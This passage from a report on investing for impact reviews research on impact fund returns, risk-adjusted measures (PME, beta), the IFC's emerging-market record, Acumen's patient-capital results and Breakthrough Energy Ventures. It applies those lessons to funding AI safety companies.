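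The actual estimate was 2.5 to 3.7 points. Errors in the predicted returns would make investors seem less sensitive to returns than they are, which would lower β and inflate the estimate. Barber and colleagues corrected for this by moving extreme predictions closer to the average. They also allowed for the possibility that some investors couldn't get into the most sought-after funds, and the estimate remained positive.

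Investors with a mission, meaning foundations and development organisations, would give up the most, between 3.4 and 6.2 percentage points of annual return. On an investment that would otherwise earn 15% a year for ten years, that reduces the final value by 26% to 43%. Willingness to accept lower returns was also high among investors under political or regulatory pressure, such as American banks that must show they serve local communities. Part of the average therefore reflects regulatory pressure rather than concern for the cause. Investors that face legal limits on investing for non-financial reasons, as many pension plans do, were less willing to give up returns.

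The cause mattered too, although the samples were small. Investors gave up the most in returns for funds that aimed to help the environment, poor people, or women and minorities. They were not reliably more or less likely to invest in funds for small businesses, health or education than in traditional funds. The researchers suspect that investors will give up more for a benefit that looks like a public good than for one that could be profitable anyway. If that is right, AI safety donors might accept much lower returns from alignment research but only slightly lower returns from security software. But the method only measures what investors were willing to give up, and they may have been wrong about how much good their money did.

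### Adjusting for risk

IRR ignores how the stock market performed while a fund held the money. The public market equivalent (PME) compares the fund with listed shares bought on the same dates. If a fund takes $100 and later returns $160 while a share index doubles, its PME is 160 / 200, or 0.8, because the same $100 in the index would have become $200. With many payments, the calculation divides each one by the index's growth since the fund began, then divides the total paid out by the total paid in.

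One weakness of the PME is that it treats every fund as being as risky as the stock market. Market beta measures how strongly an investment moves with the market. If shares rise or fall by 10%, an investment with a beta of 1 tends to move by 10% and one with a beta of 2 by 20%. Investors expect to be paid for taking this risk. If cash earns 4% and shares are expected to earn 9%, an investment with a beta of 2 should earn about 4 + 2 × 5 = 14%, because an investor could get the same exposure by borrowing money to buy more shares. A fund with a beta of 2 that earned 12% would therefore beat the index's 9% but fall short of the 14% its risk required.

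In *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022) made this adjustment for 94 impact funds that opened between 1999 and 2015. They left out funds that openly sought below-market returns. They collected financial statements from 48 of the funds and took data on the other 46 from Preqin. The comparison groups were American venture funds and a matched set, which paired each impact fund with the ordinary fund closest in size among those of the same type and opening year.

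Their adjusted measure, the generalised PME, uses discount rates that value cash and an index fund at exactly what they cost. Payments that arrive after the market has risen count for less than in the ordinary PME, because investors need them least then. The adjustment removes any apparent success that came from a fund's extra exposure to a rising market.

| | Impact funds | US venture funds | Matched funds |
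|---|---|---|---|
| Average PME | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Loss per dollar committed, before adjusting for beta | $0.20 | $0.13 | $0.03 |
| Loss per dollar committed, after adjusting for beta | $0.45 | $0.44 | $0.31 |
| Estimated beta | just above 1 | about 2 | in between |

These losses are relative to the stock market, so a fund could return more cash than it took in and still show a loss. Before the adjustment, impact funds did worst of the three groups. After it, they were level with venture funds, whose better results had come largely from a higher beta while share prices were rising. The matched funds still did better than the impact funds by $0.14 per dollar, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 94 funds, a real difference of that size would be easy to miss.

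Jeffers and colleagues also weighted funds by size, to measure the performance of the average dollar instead of the average fund. With this weighting, impact funds outperformed venture funds by $0.15 per dollar and matched funds by $0.05, though the $0.05 difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

All these figures come from the 2022 draft and have since changed. In a 2023 version, impact funds trailed the market by $0.30 and beat venture funds by $0.15. The final article appeared in 2024 and used cash flows through 2021, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital*. The article's abstract, which appears in The ESG Initiative at the Wharton School's *A Digest of Recent Research on Impact Investing*, states that impact funds did worse than the public market, "though not necessarily more so than comparable strategies".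 The ranking against venture capital has changed less than any of the dollar amounts.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Barber and colleagues found that impact funds earned lower returns, while Jeffers and colleagues found no clear shortfall compared with similar private funds. Before adjusting for beta (sensitivity to market movements), both found that impact funds did worse. The two studies differ in three main ways.

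- **Risk.** Barber and colleagues didn't have the dated cash flows needed to estimate beta. They checked that returns varied about as much among impact funds as among traditional ones, leaving out the most spectacular successes. But funds can vary equally from one another and still respond very differently to the stock market.
- **Funds.** Barber and colleagues included funds that had knowingly accepted lower returns, while Jeffers and colleagues excluded them. Including them should widen the gap.
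- **Years.** The older sample starts in 1995, in time for the best venture returns on record, and the newer one starts in 1999.

The adjusted comparison is the better guide to whether choosing companies for their impact makes a fund worse at investing. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because venture capital has often been a poor investment too. *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds*, a 2025 review, found that buyout, private debt and infrastructure funds tended to do well after adjusting for risk, while venture capital funds had mixed results and sometimes did worse than the market. A donor who wants money back to spend later could buy an index fund instead, so an impact fund that matches the average venture fund may still involve a large financial sacrifice.

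### A 58-year record from poorer countries

The IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, has the longest record. It has invested in developing countries since 1956, with a mandate to earn market returns where private capital is scarce. *Long-Run Returns to Private Equity in Emerging Markets* (Cole, Melecky and colleagues, 2026) covers all 2,509 equity investments the IFC made over 58 years, which spanned 130 countries and were worth $41 billion in 2023 dollars. The data include the failures, so the sample could not have been limited to winners in hindsight. Three of the researchers work for the World Bank Group.

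The whole portfolio had a PME of 1.15 against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most of it was shares that the IFC bought directly, which had a PME of 1.19. Subtracting the fees that a fund manager would typically have charged lowers that figure to 0.97. The IFC's stakes in other managers' funds, where it did pay fees, had a PME of 0.96. So an investor paying normal fees would have done about as well as the stock market. Fees made a larger difference than the choice between direct investments and funds. A donor who bought shares in a company directly could avoid fund fees, but would still have to pay for the expertise to choose the company.

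Other investors may not be able to copy the IFC's results. Its link to the World Bank may discourage governments from seizing its investments, and the IFC can draw on the bank's knowledge of each country. Its returns were higher in countries where finance was harder to get, and fell as banking systems grew and governments lifted controls on foreign capital. This pattern was strongest among the most successful direct investments, where a country's financial isolation mattered much more than its economic growth.

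Cole, Melecky and colleagues can't show that scarce capital caused the high returns, but the pattern fits the idea that investors earn good returns by investing where others won't. Scarce capital also makes an investment additional. A development bank could find places short of capital for decades, whereas AI safety investors may have only a year or two.

A PME can directly replace m/M, the investment's multiple divided by the market's, in the break-even condition. The table again sets a and k to 1.

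| Evidence on impact investments | Value compared with listed shares | Chance of missing money needed for investing to win |
|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues, PME estimated from IRRs and multiples | 1.00 | 0% |
| IFC's fund stakes | 0.96 | 4% |
| Jeffers and colleagues, before adjusting for beta | 0.75 | 25% |
| Jeffers and colleagues, after adjusting for beta | about 0.55 | about 45% |

Past returns therefore support almost any threshold up to about 45%. A donor with no special information about a fund might start near 25% and adjust.

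### Industry figures and missing funds

Industry benchmarks cover many more funds, with less detail about each. *2025 Impact Investing Update* (Wiek and Villegas, 2025) used data from PitchBook, a financial data company that has labelled more than 5,000 funds as impact funds. When funds were grouped by the year they opened, the median impact fund had a higher IRR than the median ordinary fund in only two of the 19 years from 2006. But impact funds own far more infrastructure and similar assets, which have had the lowest returns in private markets over the past ten years. When the paper compared each fund with a benchmark for its own strategy, region and opening year, the medians for impact and ordinary funds were very similar for every period after 2004.

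The best impact funds, though, beat the benchmark by less than the best ordinary funds did, and the worst fell further behind it. A group of funds can therefore have a normal median but a poor average. PitchBook can't identify which funds accepted lower returns on purpose, so some of the worst results may come from funds that did.

Returns also depend on where a fund invests. According to ImpactAlpha's *How emerging market impact funds can reverse the curse*, private equity impact funds in rich countries earned 18% a year over the ten years to early 2022, the same as ordinary American private equity. The article urged impact funds in developing countries to raise their returns to attract enough capital. Most AI safety companies are in rich countries, so their investors won't face much of the extra difficulty that Africa-focused funds do.

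All of these comparisons leave some funds out. Barber and colleagues had IRRs for only 76 of their 159 impact funds, but got consistent results when they looked at public pension funds, which often have to disclose their returns. Jeffers and colleagues relied partly on managers who volunteered their records. Those managers' funds had higher IRRs than the impact funds in Preqin, but similar multiples and PMEs. Cambridge Associates' *PEVC Impact Investing Benchmark Statistics 2022 Q2* (2022) uses financial statements that managers send to their investors, which are better than survey responses. But it also applies a quality screen meant to reflect what large institutions could buy, and a small first fund run by AI safety specialists might not pass. Some of the best-known impact investors aren't much help either. Acumen reports a multiple of 0.91x, and Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a large climate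 fund, doesn't disclose its returns.

Researchers also usually count fund managers' estimates of what unsold companies are worth as if they were cash. Jeffers and colleagues had to do this for a larger share of impact funds than venture funds, because the impact funds were younger.

Satisfaction surveys can't fill these gaps. According to The ESG Initiative at the Wharton School, 94% of impact investors in the GIIN's 2024 report said their financial and impact results had met or exceeded expectations. Brown asked more than 200 impact fund managers whether their job was harder than ordinary investing. Those seeking market returns generally said it wasn't, while those accepting lower returns said it was. He worries that many of the market-rate managers add nothing to what traditional investors already do. If he is right, some impact funds match ordinary returns because they make the same kinds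 of investments as traditional funds.

### AI safety companies and the AI boom

Nobody has measured the beta of AI safety companies. Jeffers and colleagues' method needs years of cash flows from many funds, and the specialist AI safety funds are only a couple of years old. The beta is probably higher than that of the impact funds, which held farms, clinics, small lenders and energy projects across many countries. AI safety companies sell mainly to AI developers and businesses adopting AI, and they raise money from investors who are excited about AI. If spending on AI fell sharply, their sales, their valuations and the number of possible buyers for the companies would probably fall together.

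A fund can advertise market-rate returns and still require a large concession from its investors if its beta is high. Suppose a safety fund is expected to earn 10% a year, cash 4% and shares 9%, as before. If the fund's beta is 1, investors should require a return of 9%, so the fund is a good investment. If its beta is 2, they should require 14%, and after ten years at 10% they would have 30% less than they would have had at 14%.

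The risk is greater for donors whose money comes from AI. Someone who holds shares in an AI developer and also invests in safety companies could lose from both at once, just as grant budgets were shrinking elsewhere. But safety work may be most valuable if AI advances quickly, which is also when these investments would probably pay out. A donor without AI wealth might reasonably accept a slightly lower return for money that arrives when it is most useful. A donor who is already rich because of AI has less need for that money. In either case, the payout has to come early enough to spend.

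Whether investors get paid depends on exits, and those on record include several sales of AI security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. The four acquired companies sold tools that help businesses protect their AI systems from attack, and their buyers were established security or networking firms. These deals show that AI security companies can find buyers. They are much weaker evidence that alignment research companies can, because a network security firm has little reason to want their work. Although a buyer's interest alone returns no cash to investors, OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire suggests that AI developers might pay far more for some of that research.

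We can't estimate an average return from four sales, because buyers announce their purchases while failed start-ups usually close quietly. Knowing the sale price also isn't enough to work out what each investor made. If a company sold for $180 million, someone who had invested at a $10 million valuation, the highest the Safe AI Fund will accept, could get back up to 18 times their money, while someone who had invested at $90 million could at most double it. Both would get less if the company had issued new shares since, or if later investors had the right to be paid first. An investor who bought into Goodfire at $1.25 billion would need a sale of at least $2.5 billion to double their money.

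Juniper's first fund opened in 2024, so if it runs for the usual ten years, its final return won't be known until about 2034. Any return it reports much earlier will depend heavily on the prices investors paid for AI companies during the boom.

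## Patient capital for companies serving the poor: Acumen

In 2001, Acumen, a New York nonprofit, started investing in companies that serve poor people, so its record is much longer than any AI safety fund's. Curran, Waldron and colleagues (2022) reviewed its first twenty years in *Investing as a Means* and found that it could expect to recover about 90 cents of each dollar invested, before running costs. The lead authors work for Acumen, but they published enough detail for outsiders to check where the losses came from.

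### Donations that become loans and shares

Patient capital is debt or equity from investors who accept longer waits, higher risk or lower returns than commercial investors do. Acumen's capital comes from donors, who give up any claim to the money. In its early years, Acumen promised them change instead of repayment. It uses the donations to make loans and buy shares, and puts loan repayments, interest and sale proceeds into its general funds to pay for running costs and new investments. Acumen has no limited partners to repay, so it can stay invested in a company for longer than a ten-year fund could.

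In 2014, for example, Acumen lent $750,000 for six years to the parent company of EthioChicken, which sells Ethiopian households hardier chickens that lay more eggs. The company repaid the whole loan, so Acumen could invest the money again.

### Returns from 2001 to 2020

Over those twenty years, Acumen invested $115 million in 123 organisations outside the United States. It recovered $37 million in cash and valued its remaining investments at $68 million, for a multiple of 0.91x. Its target was 1x, according to ImpactAlpha's *Seven lessons from Acumen’s two decades of ‘patient capital’ investing*.

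Only the $37 million, or 32 cents per dollar, had reached Acumen. Investments from the last five years were the hardest to value, since 91% of their expected returns had yet to arrive. Curran and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for companies that Acumen first backed by 2015. Acumen had put $95 million into these companies and received $35 million back. Its remaining holdings in them had cost $65 million. Acumen subtracted $32 million for failed and struggling companies and added $16 million for shares that had risen in value, which left $49 million. The multiple is therefore (35 + 49) / 95, or 0.88x, and more than half of that was still an estimate.

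### Few large successes and few buyers

Venture funds count on a rare, very large success, but none of Acumen's investments returned even 10x. Its 20 most profitable companies had a combined multiple of 2.1x, three-quarters of it still unrealized, so the successes couldn't pay for the failures.

Poor rural customers are expensive to reach and can't pay much. BioLite, which makes solar home systems, earns twice the gross margin on sales through American shops as on sales of similar products to African distributors. Companies also had to take on work outside their main business, such as lending. Ten of the 15 African companies in the portfolio offered customers loans or leases, though only two were finance companies. These costs made size important. A third of Acumen's companies made a profit in 2018, and their revenue averaged $14.4 million, compared with $3.7 million for those that lost money.

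Expected returns also depended on who paid for the service. Where a government or donor paid, as Indian states do for the ambulance company Ziqitza, Acumen's investments had an expected multiple of 1.33x. Its investments in every other business model had an expected multiple below 1x.

Acumen struggled to sell its shares even in good companies. It had bought equity in 85 companies but had sold shares in only 16, six at a profit. It had held its ten best unsold investments for an average of eight years, while by one estimate venture investors usually hold a company for 4.9 years before a merger or acquisition.

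Acumen recovered a much larger share of the money it lent than of the money it invested in equity. Debt made up 39% of the money it paid out and 71% of the money it got back. It had received $24.0 million on $46.6 million of debt, or 52 cents per dollar, and $10.0 million on $68.5 million of equity, or 15 cents. Companies repay loans from their income on agreed dates, but Acumen has to find a buyer for its shares. These figures somewhat overstate debt's advantage, because loans fall due sooner and the unsold shares may still bring in money.

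Acumen responded by designing investments that don't need an outside buyer. In 2021 it bought a convertible note from Lizard Earth, a cocoa company in Sierra Leone. For the first five years, the company pays Acumen a small fixed percentage of its previous year's revenue, so the payments stay low while the business is small. Acumen has also bought stakes in farm businesses on terms that let the company or a farmers' association buy them back over time.

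### Running costs

The 0.9x leaves out the cost of finding and supporting the companies, which Curran and colleagues put at 7–8% of assets a year. If assets stay equal to the capital invested, eight years of costs consume about 60% of that capital:

0.9 − (8 × 0.075) = 0.3x

If repayments and write-offs cut the average assets to half the capital invested, the result is 0.6x.

Acumen considers costs as a percentage of assets a poor measure for a fund with many small investments. It spends about $70,000 a year on each company, far less than a venture firm would, and a small company doesn't need proportionally less help than a large one. That is a reasonable defence of its efficiency, but it doesn't improve the return. Over eight years, the spending on each company comes to $560,000, which is again 60% of the average investment of about $935,000.

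Listed shares growing at 9% a year would return 2.0x over the same eight years. To match a grant that does as much good per dollar and is certain to supply money that companies couldn't get elsewhere, the investment needs a 55% chance of supplying such money if it returns 0.9x, and an 85% chance if it returns 0.3x. Grantmakers have staff costs too, so the 85% figure is somewhat too high.

Costs also limit how often Acumen can reuse a donation. If a fraction r of each dollar comes back for reinvestment, one donated dollar eventually pays for 1 / (1 − r) dollars of investment. That is $10 if r is 0.9 but only $1.43 if r is 0.3. Each round takes about eight years, so even if r is 0.9, a dollar pays for $2.71 of investment over 24 years. An AI safety donor who expects the most important decisions within a few years can count on only one round.

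### The pioneer gap

Acumen has argued since about 2010 that companies serving the poor face a "pioneer gap": they have outgrown their first grants but can't yet attract commercial investors. Patient capital would carry them across the gap, and commercial investors would then pay for their growth and buy out Acumen. By 2022, Curran and colleagues thought this worked best under three conditions:

- **Scale.** The company has a chance of growing rapidly within five to ten years.
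- **Margins.** It can become profitable in the long run, and it earns enough on each sale to attract large investors.
- **Later investors.** Grants and individual backers help companies start, and institutions with more money are ready to fund expansion and buy early investors' shares.

Off-grid energy met these conditions best. By 2014, Acumen had put over $3 million into d.light and M-KOPA, which sell solar lanterns and home systems. In the Kenyan town of Kericho, the number of solar products on sale rose from two in 2009 to 84, and prices fell by 65%. Nine of Acumen's off-grid companies raised more than $300 million from later investors, 11 times what Acumen had put in, though they might have raised some of that money without Acumen. Such funding lets a company grow but doesn't necessarily give early investors any cash, and even in this sector, investors in solar home systems have struggled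 to sell their stakes.

In agriculture, Acumen invested $31 million in 30 businesses between 2009 and 2020. The businesses raised only three times that amount from others. Acumen never sold a share in any of them, and all the cash it received came from loans. The businesses served an average of 3,800 farmers each in 2020. Acumen considers this some of its most valuable work, because companies that combine training, supplies and a guaranteed buyer can raise farmers' incomes considerably.

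Acumen's investments in primary care clinics mostly failed because the clinics' margins were too low. Of the nine companies it backed, one became financially sustainable, and none earned Acumen a profit. One company paid its doctors $75 an hour but never averaged more than three patient visits a day.

### Failure, fraud and abandoned customers

*Failing Forward* (Waldron, Lim and Bhandari, 2023) sorted the 120 companies that Acumen backed between 2001 and 2019 by whether they returned the capital and whether they made meaningful progress against poverty. ImpactAlpha's *Deal spotlight* praised Acumen for publishing what most other fund managers admit only in private.

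| | Made progress against poverty | Made little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Returned at least 1x | one-quarter | one-eighth |
| Returned less than 1x | three-eighths | one-quarter |

By Acumen's own yes-or-no judgements, two-thirds of the companies that returned the capital had a real impact, but so did three-fifths of those that didn't, so financial success was a weak guide to social success. This weakens the argument that paying customers show an AI safety team whether its work is useful.

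The report disguises most of the companies' names. "AssetInc" sold durable goods to poor households on credit. After raising a large equity round, it grew from 200 to 1,200 staff in three years but only doubled the team that managed its lending. Repayments fell, the company repossessed goods, and some customers ended up worse off than before. Acumen had a seat on AssetInc's board. "GrainCo", a farming company, built its own mill and expanded to pay for it, partly under pressure from impact investors. Its second-hand harvesters were broken most of the time, and its larger investors pushed it into a distressed sale.

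Acumen also tried to turn nonprofits into businesses. It financed a for-profit hospital chain, "HospiCo", led by an entrepreneur who had run nonprofit hospitals. He was used to covering costs with grants and government money, and the chain never grew beyond its first hospital. Waldron and colleagues report that every attempt to change an organisation's structure failed. Donors should be wary of urging an AI safety nonprofit to become a company just so they can invest in it.

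Acumen has also written off or written down at least $7.8 million, about 7% of the money it invested through 2020, on investments where it knows fraud or corruption played a part. Some companies misstated their revenue or hid debts, and one watered down its product. Acumen's policy is to leave such companies as quickly as possible, even at a loss.

Acumen has also left honest companies early, at a loss, because they abandoned poor customers for more profitable ones. Leaving protects the investor's mission but doesn't change the company's new strategy. The board of BURN, a Kenyan maker of efficient cookstoves, achieved more by staying involved. When the company was considering a move towards richer customers, the board supported the chief executive, who wanted to keep serving poor households. An AI safety investor might face a similar choice if a testing company dropped its research on dangerous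 models to sell routine compliance checks.

### GiveWell's challenge

The charity evaluator GiveWell considered Acumen for a grant in 2009 and turned it down. GiveWell's *Acumen Fund and social enterprise investment* concluded that Acumen was still an experiment. GiveWell objected that Acumen didn't directly track its companies' social impact, had no information on how its investments affected jobs, wouldn't disclose how its loans were performing and had not yet sold any equity. It also noted that VisionSpring, one of Acumen's borrowers, raised money from donors, so donations might repay the loan.

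Brian Trelstad of Acumen replied that returning customers were evidence of value, that routine impact studies would cost too much, and that working with private companies limited what Acumen could publish. He was confident the portfolio would return all the invested capital. GiveWell answered that growing sales showed only that money was being spent, and that returns on the equity would be a better test.

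The later results partly support both sides. The 0.88x estimate covers more companies than Acumen owned in 2009, but it suggests Trelstad was only moderately too optimistic. However, the equity returns that GiveWell wanted to see had barely arrived eleven years later. Acumen has since answered the complaint about secrecy with unusually detailed reports, and it now surveys customers. But neither a portfolio multiple nor a customer survey can settle GiveWell's remaining question about what would have happened without the investments.

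### The accounts to 2025 and the newer funds

By the end of 2025, Acumen had invested $196.5 million in 216 companies, including American ones that the 2022 review left out. Acumen's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2026) shows that money from earlier investments covered only about a sixth of the $12.1 million it invested in 2025. It received $0.36 million from selling shares and partnership stakes, $0.44 million in loan repayments and roughly $1.3 million in interest and dividends. Donations, at $42.4 million, still finance most of Acumen's work.

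Portfolio management cost $25.0 million, about twice the amount invested that year. The $25.0 million isn't comparable with the earlier 7–8%, because it includes grants and donated professional services, and the accounts also cover a subsidiary that manages newer funds.

The loans look less safe than they did. At the end of 2024, Acumen rated 70% of its $11.8 million in loans as performing. A year later it rated almost none of the remaining $10.6 million that way and had moved the rest to "monitoring", which means the borrower is behind on payments or in weaker health. Most borrowers were still paying on time, and only $1.5 million was overdue. Still, debt's better record up to 2020 doesn't guarantee the current loans will do as well. Acumen had also taken $17.0 million off the value of equity and fund stakes that cost $107.7 million. It rarely marks shares up before a sale, so its accounts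 may undervalue the best companies.

Acumen now also sponsors funds that are meant to repay outside investors. Its first, KawiSafi, raised $67 million for clean energy in Africa, including $19 million from Acumen. The Acumen Resilient Agriculture Fund raised $58 million, with a layer of patient capital that absorbs some losses before other investors do. It backs digital platforms, financial services and companies that pool farmers' crops, which are better suited to equity investment than most farm businesses. In 2025, Acumen began operating a second KawiSafi fund with $40.5 million in commitments, including only $2.7 million from Acumen. It also set up a second agriculture fund and a fund that lends to off-grid energy companies across Africa.

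It's too early to say whether these funds will return more than the donated money did. By the end of 2025, Acumen had paid $19.1 million into the first KawiSafi fund, and its stake was worth $14.3 million, down from $16.6 million a year earlier. The stake's value excludes any cash the fund had already returned to Acumen.

Acumen still uses concessionary money where commercial lenders won't lend. Its Hardest-to-Reach programme had invested nearly $12 million in eight companies by the end of 2024, according to Acumen's *2024 Annual Report*. One of them, Yellow, sells solar systems in Malawi. Yellow buys its inventory in dollars but earns Malawian kwacha, so Acumen lent it dollars and agreed to take the first part of the repayment in kwacha, bearing the loss on that part if the kwacha falls.

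### The three conditions applied to AI safety companies

Acumen's companies mostly sold to poor households in countries with weak currencies, whereas AI safety companies can sell to some of the richest firms in the world, so Acumen's 0.9x isn't a forecast for AI safety. But the three conditions can help a donor see which companies have problems that patient capital could solve. The judgements in the table are rough because private companies rarely publish their margins.

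| Type of company | Scale | Margins | Later investors and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and identity | Good: the same software can serve many firms | Probably good | Strong for security: established firms have bought several companies |
| Testing advanced models | Limited: few developers, much skilled labour | Possible if developers keep paying | Some: Apollo Research and Alice have raised venture money |
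| Interpretability | Possible if it becomes a standard engineering tool | Unproven | Strong for Goodfire, untested for others |
| Insurance and standards | Good if a standard spreads | Unknown until claims arrive | Uncertain |
| Hardware verification | Good if governments or chip buyers require it | Unknown | Uncertain |
| Alignment research without a product | Poor | Poor | Mostly limited to AI developers |

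Security companies come closest to meeting all three conditions, so they seldom need a donor. The conditions show where early money can lead to growth, but not whether someone else would have supplied it. If Goodfire is typical, interpretability companies also seldom need a donor, because any pioneer gap Goodfire faced lasted less than a year.

Testing companies look more like Acumen's farm businesses. They can do valuable work and earn a steady income without becoming large enough for a venture fund. A share of revenue may suit them better than equity. Suppose a donor gives a testing company $500,000 in return for 5% of its revenue until the company has paid back $600,000. Repayment takes six years if revenue stays at $2 million a year, and four if it grows from there by 30% a year. The donor can get the money back without finding a buyer for the company, though the company needs customers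 from the start.

Insurance and hardware verification companies may need patient capital most. An insurer can't know its margins until it has paid claims for several years, and demand for hardware verification may depend on rules that governments haven't written. A patient shareholder could keep such a company in business in the meantime, but would be betting on regulation as much as on the company.

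Like Acumen's clinics, alignment research without a product doesn't earn enough to cover its costs, but for a different reason. Many of the clinics' patients couldn't afford the full cost of care. AI developers could afford the research, but they have little reason to pay for all of it because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Waiting longer for repayment won't fix that, and a grant is usually simpler than an investment.

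Supporting a company for two years at Acumen's $70,000 a year would cost $140,000, more than the $100,000 that the Safe AI Fund first invests in a company. A fund making investments of that size has to give each company much less help, find donors to pay for the support, or rely on a rare large success to cover it.

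## Long-horizon venture capital for climate technology: Breakthrough Energy Ventures

Investors in Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the climate fund that Bill Gates founded, expect a profit, unlike the donors who fund Acumen. But the fund's founders gave it twenty years to produce one, instead of the usual ten, after other venture investors had lost billions of dollars on clean energy.

### The first clean-technology boom

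In 2006, Silicon Valley investors began putting large sums into "cleantech", mainly solar panels, batteries and biofuels. Fossil fuel prices were rising, governments were offering subsidies, and several solar companies had just listed at high valuations. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) reports that venture firms invested more than $25 billion in the sector between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Entrepreneurs founded 75 cleantech companies in 2007 but only 24 in 2013.

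Gaddy and colleagues, who worked with the MIT Energy Initiative, used public data on companies that raised their first major venture round in those years. They estimated how much that round's investors had got back by the end of 2014. More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment. The results varied greatly by type of company.

| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested |
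|---|---|
| Energy software, including smart thermostats | about $3.50 |
| Finance for building solar farms and similar projects | about $0.25 |
| Other services, such as recycling and efficiency advice | about $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | about $0.05 |

Even the software result depended a lot on one company, the thermostat maker Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. Cleantech companies first funded in 2010 earned an IRR of 45%, but without Nest they lost 23% a year.

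Gaddy and colleagues gave four reasons why companies based on new science and engineering did so badly:

- **Time.** Getting new science to work took longer than the three to five years that investors wanted to wait.
- **Cost.** Companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the technology.
- **Margins.** They had to compete with cheap Chinese solar panels, oil and gas, which left little money for research.
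- **Buyers.** Utilities and industrial firms seldom bought risky start-ups, and wouldn't pay much for future growth when they did.

The lack of buyers for cleantech start-ups helps explain why medical start-ups did better, even though both need years of research and expensive production. Drug companies often buy a start-up after its product has passed important tests but before regulators approve it, so early investors get paid without funding the remaining work. About 6% of the medical companies were sold on favourable terms, compared with fewer than 4% of the cleantech ones.

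A longer fund life solves only the first of the four problems. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion for electric cars and a charging network and still went bankrupt. More time would not have made Solyndra's unusual solar tubes cheaper than Chinese panels.

The study is also weaker evidence about patient investing than about ordinary venture capital. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money or reaching an exit. They defended the rule by noting that over 80% of companies that raised money or exited had done so within three years. But the rule counts as failures the slow successes that a patient investor hopes to find. The study shows that most cleantech companies failed on a venture fund's schedule, but it can't show how many would have succeeded on a longer one.

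### Twenty years instead of ten

Gates and a group of other wealthy investors promised money for early-stage clean energy at the Paris climate summit in 2015, and announced Breakthrough Energy Ventures a year later. *Bill Gates Is Heading a $1 Billion Clean Energy Venture Fund* (Korosec, 2016) lists Jeff Bezos, Jack Ma and Vinod Khosla among the backers. Another backer was John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, who had said in 2007 that green technology could be bigger than the internet. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, also invested.

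IndustryWeek described Breakthrough as a 20-year fund for risky, long-term technology. Its backers were rich enough to leave their money in it for that long. Its staff could judge the science. Jim Cabot, a managing director of the fund, reported in *Breakthrough Energy Ventures* (2023) that more than half of its 32 team members had a PhD or had run a start-up.

Breakthrough also required each company's technology to have the potential to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least half a gigaton a year, or about 1% of the world's total. It is doubtful that anyone can estimate this decades in advance, but the rule excludes companies that could succeed commercially while doing little for the climate. The American environmental group EDF (2016) reported that Breakthrough also required existing scientific proof that the idea could work and the potential to attract other investors.

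The first fund raised $1 billion and the second raised $1.25 billion in 2021, according to New Private Markets. Breakthrough amended its regulatory filing for a third fund on 31 July 2024 (Breakthrough Energy Ventures, *Form D/A*, 2024), and Axios (2024) reported that the fund had raised $839.4 million. A spokesperson wouldn't give a total at the time, so the third fund may have grown since. On these figures, the three funds total about $3.1 billion. Breakthrough also has a separate Select fund, which has made later investments in companies already in the portfolio.

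Holmes reported for PBS that when the first fund launched, Gates expected a shortage of good companies to limit it more than a shortage of money. The team behind the Transformative AI Fund now thinks the same about AI safety. Gates predicted that the money would encourage people to start good companies, but a longer fund life doesn't create more of them.

### The portfolio after ten years

Breakthrough made its first investment in December 2017 and has now backed more than 130 companies, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026* (2026). Its number of investors has grown from 20 to more than 75. Form Energy is manufacturing batteries that store electricity for long periods, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building fusion equipment. According to Breakthrough Energy's *Deployment in Action*, Antora is shipping large thermal batteries and Redwood Materials operates one of North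 America's largest microgrids.

These are signs of technical and commercial progress, but they don't measure investors' returns. The 2026 letter gives neither an IRR nor a multiple. Managing partner Rodi Guidero, who wrote it, warns that not every company will succeed but names none that has failed, so readers can't estimate the failure rate from the letter either.

Cabot was more optimistic in 2023, when he showed a slide on the power law, venture capital's reliance on a few very large successes. He gave the usual rule that 20% of investments "will make the fund", then said Breakthrough had so far seen "the inverse", presumably meaning that most of its companies were doing well and only a minority were in trouble.

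That is weak evidence about returns. The oldest investments were barely five years old, and a young company can look healthy for as long as someone keeps funding it. The MIT study would have excluded any company that had raised money in the previous three years, because its outcome was still unknown. A venture fund with a low failure rate can also return less than one with a high failure rate. A fund returns 1.6x before fees if 80% of its investments double and the rest fail, but 3.0x if 20% return 15x and the rest fail.

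### What Fervo's listing was worth

Breakthrough's clearest exit is Fervo Energy, a Houston company that drills for underground heat and uses it to generate electricity. Fervo listed on Nasdaq on 13 May 2026. It sold 70 million shares at $27 each, at a market value of more than $10 billion, according to JPT's *Geothermal Firm Fervo Energy Debuts on US Stock Market*. The sale raised about $1.9 billion, more than Breakthrough's whole first fund.

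The prospectus, Fervo Energy (2026), contains enough detail to calculate part of Breakthrough's return. The Select fund bought shares for about $7.5 million in December 2024 and $17.5 million in December 2025. The shares bought with that $25 million became 2.56 million shares when Fervo consolidated its stock before the listing.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the Select fund's shares | Multiple |
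|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, May | $27.00 | $69 million | 2.8x |
| Early October, before a critical report | $14.33 | $37 million | 1.5x |
| Later in October | about $10 | $26 million | 1.0x |
| December | about $13.50 | $35 million | 1.4x |

The October prices come from Heatmap News' *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026). Rising interest rates had already hurt clean energy shares, and Fervo had told investors that transmission problems might limit its output in 2027. Then Morpheus Research, a firm that profits when a share price falls, alleged that Fervo's pilot project was losing heat and that its first commercial plant had water problems. The shares have roughly halved since the listing, according to a German market report, *Fervo Energy* (2026).

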